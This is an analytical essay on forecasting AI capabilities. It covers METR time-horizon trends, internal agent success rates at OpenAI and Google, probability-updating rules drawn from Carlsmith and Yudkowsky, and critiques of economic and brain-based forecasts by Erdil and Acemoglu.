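Whether a 50% success rate is any use depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person redoes the task after every failure, the average time they spend is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

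so they save time whenever *c* is less than *pH*. With a four-hour task and a 50% success rate, delegation pays if the check takes less than two hours. A programmer who can run a set of tests in five minutes saves nearly half the working time. A lawyer who has to reread every source to check a memo may save nothing, and if the check misses mistakes, the formula no longer applies.

Marcus also stresses that the chart covers only software and doesn't measure, for example, whether an AI can watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss its key plot points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurement beyond software, with a method that can use overall success rates when results on individual tasks are missing. On METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the usual method, and mostly within 25%. METR found similar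 exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. So the chart may show fairly well how fast AI is improving in another field while being a very poor guide to what AI can do there now.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths in its own research work. Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, with its new model Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduces the model as one for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. Naam compares this evidence with what would be expected from benchmarks at an 80% success rate.

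| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 80% horizon | about 16 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Projection from benchmarks | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| The projection in hours | about 9 | about 6 |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. The projections are based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index, not on measurements. Mythos Preview had the last 80% horizon on METR's chart for the old tasks, at about four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is still a very large gap but less than half the one Naam reports.

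The internal figures also measure something different. OpenAI explains in its September report that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, whenever it could determine the true outcome.

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR, in advance | Researchers, as they work |
| Length of a task | Mostly timed attempts by newcomers | An estimate of the time a person would need |
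| Judge of success | A program, with human review of suspicious cases | An AI classifier |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare, because the tasks have clear goals | Left out |

Differences in how task length is measured may account for much of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates are based on a researcher who knows the code, a task that METR would label as ten hours might count as one hour. This would explain at most a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three. But OpenAI does not say what kind of person its estimates are based on, so outsiders cannot make the correction properly.

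The success rate could fall if researchers keep the easy jobs for themselves, or rise if they learn what the agents do well and hand over more of it. In OpenAI's November report, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, agents would succeed at 52% overall. If coding rose to four-fifths of the total, the rate would fall to 36% without any change in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix did change during the year, so better delegation may explain part of the improvement.

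In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a hint after three hours fails by METR's standard, even though its user may be very satisfied with it.

Naam is therefore right that METR's hours are not equivalent to hours of ordinary work. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it compares a projection for tidy tasks with an estimate for the work people at one company chose to delegate. That company is unusually favourable for AI agents, with expert users and plenty of computing power, so the gap could be larger at a typical firm.

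### The choice of 80%

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart would predict. If this is right and continues, the chart is wrong about the pace of progress as well as the current level.

A rough calculation with OpenAI's published success rates shows how much this conclusion depends on the choice of 80%. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The calculation treats these groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draws the type of curve METR uses through both points.

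| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The internal 50% horizon grew about as fast as the one on METR's chart, but the 80% horizon hardly grew because success on the longer tasks improved more in log-odds than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. METR's own 80% horizons have the same weakness.

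The 80% estimates are also fragile, since they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and the doubling time less than eight months. The 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. Naam's estimate uses more data than this calculation, because OpenAI's charts cover more than two task lengths. But a slow trend at 80% and a fast one at 50% can both accurately describe the same agents.

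Even the 50% horizon grew more slowly than the index implies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. At five points per doubling, 16.4 points a year would make the horizon 3.8 times as long in seven months. In the rough calculation, the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long and the 80% horizon 1.3 times. This gives some support to Naam's view that benchmark scores are rising faster than performance on real work, though the period was short and the set of tasks changed.

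### A wrong level with the right growth rate

A chart can be badly wrong about the length of the horizon and still right about its growth rate. Suppose the horizon in real work is always the benchmark horizon divided by a constant *k*. The doubling time is then the same for both, as it is with a uniform error in the human times. If the doubling time is *D* months, the real-work horizon reaches any given length *D* log<sub>2</sub> *k* months after the benchmark horizon does.

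A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a delay of 20 months if the doubling time is four months and 35 months if it is seven. Even the factor of more than 100 that Naam finds for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, is only about seven doublings. So someone who accepts Naam's factor of 33 but thinks it is constant should move dates two or three years later and otherwise keep the trend.

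If *k* grows, the delay gets longer every year. If benchmark horizons double every four months and the gap doubles every twelve, horizons in real work double every six months, because 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. The table shows how long it would take for an 80% horizon to grow from 16 minutes to 40 hours, a normal working week.

| Doubling time in real work | Time to a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 years 5 months |
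| 6 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 7 months | 4 years 3 months |
| 19 months | 11 years 5 months |

The growth rate matters far more here than the current gap. A forecaster would expect the week-long horizon in 2038 with the 19-month doubling time, but in early 2029 with the four-month one.

A widening gap could arise because, as Marcus suggests, companies build their tools around the tests, and current methods work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If so, benchmark scores would keep improving faster than performance on messy work, and forecasts of economic effects should rely on those scores less each year. But the gap could also widen because researchers trust better agents with harder tasks of the same length. A company could distinguish between the two explanations by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

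Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports Marcus's explanation. Researchers interviewed by the company still criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI, and good judgement is hard for a computer to check. But these complaints don't show how fast the weakness is shrinking, which a forecaster would need to know to correct the trend. Finding out will be difficult because, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

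### From the number to a conclusion

OpenAI's researchers value their best coding agents, even though an 80% horizon of 16 minutes sounds too short to be of much use. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. When asked separately about staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team. These choices were hypothetical, but there are also signs of the agents' value in daily work. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held advice sessions have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

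Much of the agents' work needs correction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. Agents with a short horizon can still be highly valuable because researchers give them many small jobs, check the results and run several agents at once.

A more direct way to show what a capability gain means in practice is to measure how much faster people work with the better model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight active working hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.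 A manager can use that number without understanding log-odds. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well because the program's running time shows immediately whether a change has helped.

Estimates by people who use the models can be much higher. Infobae reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

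Experts also disagree about why the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. The disagreement matters for forecasts because a company can't keep raising its spending at the same rate forever, but AI may keep speeding up research. More data might not settle the question, since METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's confidential evidence and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

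Companies' goals leave just as much room for judgement. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the announcement gives no task length or success rate. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend to that month has to decide whether an automated researcher needs a horizon of a week or a year, at a 50% or 99% success rate, and whether the work can be divided into shorter pieces.

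Marcus and Todd both used a measure of AI capability to guess what models can do in practice. After seeing Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, Marcus had a "strong intuition" that the model would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Todd used Anthropic's capabilities index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Marcus's guess is easier to check because it predicts a score on a specific test made up of real paid projects.

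## How much should an impressive new system change a forecast?

People often change their forecasts after trying a new AI model. GPT-4, for example, left many people much more worried about AI. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that something has gone wrong if they could have predicted their own reaction. Someone who expects the next model to be impressive, and expects to change their mind when they see it, should change their mind now.

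The essay is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but its argument applies to any probability, including the chance that AI can do a certain job by a certain year.

### A limit on future changes of mind

The argument relies on a rule from probability theory that a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because nothing frightening has happened yet, they are contradicting their own expectations.

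The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose a forecaster's probability is *p*, *q* is the chance that it will ever reach *k* times *p*, and they stop revising it once it gets there. The cases where it reaches *kp* contribute *q* × *kp* to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. The average must equal *p*, so *qkp* is at most *p*, and *q* is at most 1/*k*. For someone who starts at 1%, the limits are as follows.

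| Probability reached later | Greatest possible chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |

Suppose this person gives a 1% chance that AI will be able to run a research laboratory by 2030, and a 30% chance that next year's best model will impress them enough to raise that forecast to 10%. Those cases alone contribute 0.3 × 10% = 3% to the average of their possible forecasts next year. So they must either raise today's forecast to at least 3% or accept that they are less likely to be so impressed than they said.

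The limit applies to confident people too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of something should assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%, because their doubt would have to grow a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. These numbers imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He realised that he would be far more worried than that when faced with machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

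### Changes in a foreseeable direction

A good forecaster should expect their probability to stay the same on average, but they can sometimes predict which way it will move. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of becoming much less confident.

Carlsmith also borrows an example from Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers. You are in a boat on a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is now 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. You can foresee this rise even though you will probably survive.

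AI forecasts can behave the same way. Suppose someone thinks that progress will probably continue next year, but that even if it does, AI probably won't automate research by 2030. Their probability of automation by 2030 should rise slightly as each new model arrives on schedule. That could mean a rise from 8% to 10%, but not to 50%. A forecaster who jumps to 50% after an expected model either learned something else or had the wrong probability before.

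Expected dates can also move predictably. In a comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a reader imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes 20 rolls on average. With one roll a year, there is a 95% chance that the first roll fails and the expected date moves a year later, and a 5% chance that it succeeds, 19 years ahead of the expected date. These shifts balance, since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. So a forecaster who always says that advanced AI is twenty years away isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

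### When only the gut is surprised

Carlsmith noticed that his gut feelings often differed from his explicit forecasts. He knew that language models improved steadily with more data and computing power, and he expected this to continue, but when he first used the models of early 2023, part of him was surprised that they were real. Soon afterwards, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading about this made him more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

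He calls this "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he got from Trevor Levin. A forecaster can check by asking what probability they would have given the result a month earlier. If that probability is high, the result contains little new information, however strange it feels to see.

He still wouldn't ignore gut reactions. A soldier at the front understands what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the correct count may not, and words like "superintelligence" may need the same kind of understanding. People will also have more evidence later. And people who want others to override their instincts are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence.

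There are exceptions. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate in advance. Gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith suggests that when AI does something people used to find frightening, it seems harmless because it happens in the ordinary world, where they are wearing the same socks and their back still hurts.

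Gut reactions deserve less weight in forecasts of the pace of AI progress than Carlsmith gives them in judging danger. The experiments on exponential growth found large and consistent errors in people's intuitions, so these intuitions are more like the nervous flyer's than the soldier's. A strong reaction is still a good reason to look for something the written forecast left out.

If a forecaster finds that the old number was careless, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the best current estimate, even if the old number implied that such a move was almost impossible. A person who once put the risk at one in five million and now thinks it is 20% shouldn't settle for something in between to look consistent. The limit of 1/*k* describes an ideal reasoner, and few people have worked out how they would respond to every possible piece of evidence.

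### Writing expectations down first

Before a release, a forecaster can write down which results would be below, on or above expectation, and how likely each would be under different views of AI progress. This can keep the forecaster from later believing they expected the result all along, or from mistaking excitement for surprise.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that progress will stay steady over the next few years, a 25% chance that it is slowing and a 25% chance that it is speeding up. They choose ranges for the next model's time horizon and write down these invented probabilities.

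| Result | If progress is slowing | If it is steady | If it is speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below expectation | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| On expectation | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Above expectation | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Once the result is known, they multiply their starting probability for each view by the number in the matching row, then scale the three products to add up to 100%. For a result above expectation, the products are 2.5%, 10% and 12.5%, which scale to 10%, 40% and 50%.

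| Forecast | Slowing | Steady | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After a result below expectation | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After a result on expectation | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After a result above expectation | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A model that meets expectations changes the forecast only a little, even if it amazes everyone who tries it. It makes both a slowdown and a speed-up less likely. One result above expectation is far from conclusive. A second in a row would raise the chance of a speed-up from 50% to about 74%, or somewhat less if both models came from one company and exceeded expectations for the same reason.

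The written expectation should also cover how the model gets its result. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks AI manages tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a success may show more about the task than about AI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess with methods of little use for anything else. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go in 2016, relied much more on general learning methods, and Yudkowsky considered it stronger evidence of progress in AI.

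### Naming feats in advance

People can also test their expectations by naming specific feats. At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had largely agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

One prediction was that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. This is hard to grade because it is unclear whether the robot must cope with any kitchen or just one it has practised in. Housework is still difficult for AI, as simulated robots showed in November 2026 when they tried to load a dishwasher.

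The other suggestion concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which readers need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. The best systems were right 50% to 60% of the time, and the panellist felt confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years. One reached 70% within months. The prediction held for the two years, but by the summer of 2019 a language model had scored about 90%.

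Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from a worked-out model of progress. He argued that if they could rule out general intelligence for decades, they should have had many weaker predictions ready for the next two years. This is only partly fair, since a parent can be sure that a toddler won't be an engineer in five years without being able to name the simplest thing the child won't do next month. But answering his question does make people use what they know about a field instead of repeating a general attitude to it.

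In 2022, the year before GPT-4's release, the forum thread *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* asked participants to name a feat that they thought GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of managing. If their idea seemed more likely than that, they had to make it more impressive. The thread also distinguished impressive feats from surprising ones. For example, reversing a long text would have been surprising for a language model, but not impressive.

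| Guess | Stated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A grandmaster rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests | About 5% | No. OpenAI reported a rating of 392, and a grandmaster needs 2,400 |
| The best translation available in every language, without extra training | About 5% | No. Specialised systems were still better in many less common languages |
| Work as a middling professional tutor in most subjects | 5%, then 10–20% | Arguable, because the guess included no test |
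| An AI solves a Millennium Prize problem within five years | Expected, though not from GPT-4 | Yes. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

One would expect two predictions given a 5% chance to fail, and judging whether the participants were well calibrated would take dozens of such guesses. Their later comments are more informative. Four months after the Codeforces guess, the participant who made it was 95% sure that no model would reach grandmaster in 2023, which was right, and thought it quite unlikely that one would in 2024. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had a rating of 2,727, although the public couldn't use o3 until the following April.

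The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. One participant with a background in mathematics said that it would be "truly shocking" if AI solved one within a decade, and that an AI would probably find it easier to dominate humanity. AI has now solved one first, although the participant expected that to be harder. The participant has good reason to raise their estimate of AI's abilities, but also to conclude that skill in mathematics is a worse guide to other kinds of power than they thought.

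### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 shows how people's expectations can affect how they judge a release. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, after months of publicity from Altman, and promised it would make ChatGPT like an expert with a doctorate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) describes a divided response. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" (Fortune, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), users mocked its simple mistakes in maths and geography and complained that they could no longer choose older models, which OpenAI then restored.

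Much of the unhappiness with GPT-5 was weak evidence about the pace of progress. GPT-5 was a collection of models, some that answered quickly and others that reasoned at length, so many users may have been judging the quick ones. Others missed an older model they had grown attached to, and The Week's *GPT-5* cites a journalist who thought some of the unhappiness was more emotional than technical.

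GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was one and a half times as long as that of o3, released less than four months earlier. That pace implies a doubling time of about 200 days, close to the long-run average. GPT-5's horizon was also about 34 times as long as GPT-4's. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had greatly impressed people, was only a factor of eight by Lee's figures. But users had already seen o1 and o3 before GPT-5 came out. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, says those two models had shocked people since GPT-4 and describes the other releases as incremental. People who judged GPT-5 by its name expected another leap like GPT-4, but they had already seen most of that improvement in earlier releases.

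### Greenblatt's update

At the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought AI might advance very fast that year, because companies could greatly expand reinforcement learning and were planning bigger training runs. In that case, he writes in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the best models might have had 8-hour horizons by August. By July he no longer expected this. His median for GPT-5 was 2 hours 45 minutes, and he said more than six hours would be far above the trend.

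| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| 2025, up to GPT-5 | About 135 days |
| Needed to go from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to 8 hours in August 2025 | About 70 days |

Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than before, but only about half as fast as the 8-hour scenario required. Greenblatt also suspected that o3 had brought a one-time jump, after which progress had returned to its usual pace. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

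The later date moved less because, although the lack of a leap made very early automation less likely, another year of steady growth also made it less likely that progress had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

One reader thought this was too large a reaction to a single release, since OpenAI might have aimed for a cheap model instead of its most impressive one. The reply on the Redwood Research blog was that the change was mostly a response to all of 2025, and GPT-5 only prompted the write-up.

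Carlsmith's rule can be used to check the size of the change. Suppose that 8-hour horizons would have raised the forecast from 25% to 45%, and that their absence lowered it to 15%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average 25% only if 8-hour horizons had a one-in-three chance of appearing. If Greenblatt had thought them much less likely than that, a ten-point drop was too large. The 45% is invented, but any forecaster who writes down such a number in advance can do the same check.

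### The same forecast in 2026

Greenblatt revised the new estimate about six months later. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. (SWE stands for software engineering.) Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above his expectations. That alone would have changed his estimate little, since some models are bound to be better than expected, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

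GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours on METR's newer task collection. If the longest horizon had doubled every 170 days from there, it would have reached about six hours by February 2026, half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. But that estimate was too uncertain to rule out the six-hour forecast, so it couldn't by itself have justified switching to a faster one.

Greenblatt also drew on his own experiments, in which he gave AI agents two huge software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. Both projects were easy to check, so the agents could write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. He had expected horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, and now thought they were about twenty times as long. But he also found that the agents still had poor judgement, which was improving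 much more slowly than their other abilities.

In hindsight, Greenblatt's August 2025 update went in the wrong direction. But it was a reasonable response to a year without the leap he had thought possible, and even a careful forecaster will sometimes update away from the truth. Nobody can grade either the 15% or the 30% yet, because the deadline is two years away. The factor of four was a clearer error, as he says himself.

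Many people changed their minds more abruptly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, although it was right on the existing trend. That winter's agents surprised Wiblin too, even though Epoch's capabilities index had been rising quickly for over a year.

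In July 2026 Wiblin reviewed the year's main evidence and asked whether each item differed from what he had expected. Useful agents had arrived about a year early, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone predicted, so both moved his AGI forecast earlier. METR's time horizons had doubled every four months, which was impressive but did not surprise him, so it did not change his forecast. The models' poor results at running real businesses moved it later. At a café in Stockholm, for example, an AI manager ordered 120 eggs without any way to cook them. Overall, he expected AGI about a year sooner than he had in January.

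He was unsure what to make of AI's progress in mathematics. An OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, but he was slightly surprised that AI had not achieved more in the field. He decided to assume from then on that it would become superhuman at mathematics, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later, though spectacular, should have changed his forecast very little. He had also said that his forecast would change if a model made sudden leaps of insight instead of patiently trying known methods. Someone would have to study how the model arrived at the proof to find out whether it had done so.

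## Can either method predict abilities that AI does not yet have?

Greenblatt and Wiblin mostly forecast abilities that AI already had to some degree, such as writing software. In March 2025 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued that extrapolation works well for such tasks but fails for tasks that AI can't do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate its effects.

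One reason is that a score of 0% has no log-odds, because zero has no logarithm, so a forecaster can't draw a trend line from it. Suppose an AI system fails all 50 attempts at a task. Its true success rate might be 5%, since a system that good would still fail 50 times in a row about one time in thirteen, or it might be 0.1%. If its log-odds then rise by 0.71 a year, the same increase as from 2% to 4%, it will succeed half the time after about four years if it started at 5%, but only after nearly ten if it started at 0.1%.

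Trend extrapolation can sometimes predict a new ability if AI has already made progress on easier tasks measured on the same scale. In 2019, no model could do a software task that takes people an hour, but models could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and METR's trend line through those short tasks extends to the hour-long ones. Erdil gave robotics and remote office work as examples of areas that lacked a good scale in early 2025.

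### Past mistakes about what AI would do

Erdil's historical examples are mostly subjective extrapolations, in which people looked at the most successful AI of their day and imagined a better version of it. The earliest, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of jobs were at risk from automation. Erdil quotes their claim that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write "a set of procedures or rules" for every situation. Deep learning soon proved this wrong, since neural networks learn from examples.

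The quotation is unfair to the paper, though. On the next two pages, Frey and Osborne explain that computers were already moving beyond rule-based tasks to any task with enough data. They also predicted that algorithms would learn to program from large databases of code and eventually outdo human programmers.

Frey and Osborne's real mistake was about which tasks would stay hard. They named perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence as the three bottlenecks. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they recall that they had therefore rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low-risk. Within ten years, language models and image generators had greatly weakened the creative and social bottlenecks. The perception and manipulation bottleneck, which they expected to last at least another decade or two, is still largely there.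 In 2023 they suggested that language models might already be close to their upper limit, partly because training data could not grow much further. Reasoning models arrived the following year and improved in another way.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as cheap prediction in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. By prediction they meant filling in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or what object a photograph shows. In a passage reprinted by Outlook Business, they wrote that "Prediction does not get us HAL", the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Erdil thinks generative AI overturned this view. But language models also work by predicting, one word at a time, and the White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extended the description to cover them. The description still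 applies because it is broad enough to fit almost any AI system, which also makes it nearly useless for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

Erdil's third example is a table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) explained that nearly all recent progress came from systems that turn an input into a simple response, such as a photograph into a label. Erdil points out that the table omits answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics. However, Ng was describing what AI could do at the time, and he allowed that a breakthrough might come. His only forecast was a rule of thumb that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second.

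Ng's one-second rule fits METR's trend closely. Going from one second in November 2016 to Claude Mythos Preview's roughly 16 hours in spring 2026 takes about 16 doublings, or one every seven months. The match is partly luck, because Ng's one second was a guess about quick judgements, such as whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Someone who knew the doubling time in 2016 still could not have used it to predict that the 16-hour tasks would be in programming.

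### Acemoglu's estimate of AI's economic effect

Erdil has recently criticized mainly a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four numbers.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to language models, by share of US wages | 20% |
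| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 30% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 50% |

The first two numbers give 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks. The last two give a cost saving of 30% × 50% = 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7% over ten years. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% fall in cost into a 17.6% rise in productivity (1/0.85 is about 1.176).

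This is close to Acemoglu's figure. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a maximum gain of 0.71% in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. But Erdil describes the figure as a gain in output, which can grow by more than productivity if higher productivity attracts investment.

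The assumption that AI keeps its present abilities comes from the 20% figure, which counts the tasks that the language models of 2023 could affect and stays fixed for a decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework with newer data. It too counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

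Acemoglu considered harder tasks, but concluded that they would make the gains smaller. He argues that early studies of AI's benefits covered tasks that are easy to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. The poor research judgement of the agents at OpenAI suggests that he had identified a real difficulty.

Correcting the 20% alone would not produce a dramatic forecast either. If AI could do every task but the other three numbers stayed the same, the gain would be 23% × 15%, or about 3.5%. To transform the economy, AI must also become worth using for most tasks and save much more on each one. That would probably happen if AI became cheaper and more reliable, but Erdil's argument about missing abilities doesn't show how soon. Acemoglu's forecast runs until about 2034, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet.

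### Reasoning from the brain

For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil recommends starting from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used this approach in 1999. He estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer speed, and predicted that AI would reach human level in 2029. Erdil lists four things that should be enough to match the brain at any mental task.

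- *Computing power to run the system.* The brain has about 100 trillion connections, each active between 1 and 100 times a second. Erdil takes this as equivalent to about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second.
- *Computing power to train it.* A person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds by the age of 30, so a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations while it learns.
- *Data.* The system needs as much as a person takes in over the same period.
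- *A learning algorithm as good as the brain's.* The brain's connections hold perhaps 100 terabytes of information and the genome only a few hundred megabytes, so genes can't specify what an adult knows. They can specify only a basic design, some instincts and a way of learning.

AI companies already have the first three for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, according to a limit from thermodynamics. He estimates that people have so far used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations on AI, and that this total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that people are equally likely to find the algorithm during each tenfold increase between today's total and 10<sup>45</sup>.

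Thousandfold growth is three tenfold increases. Starting from 10<sup>30</sup>, there are 15 such increases before 10<sup>45</sup>, so the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, it is 3/19, or 16%, which puts Erdil's "around 20%" at the top of his range. He halves the 20% to 10% in case the model is wrong. He adds that the real chance should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, but he doesn't know by how much.

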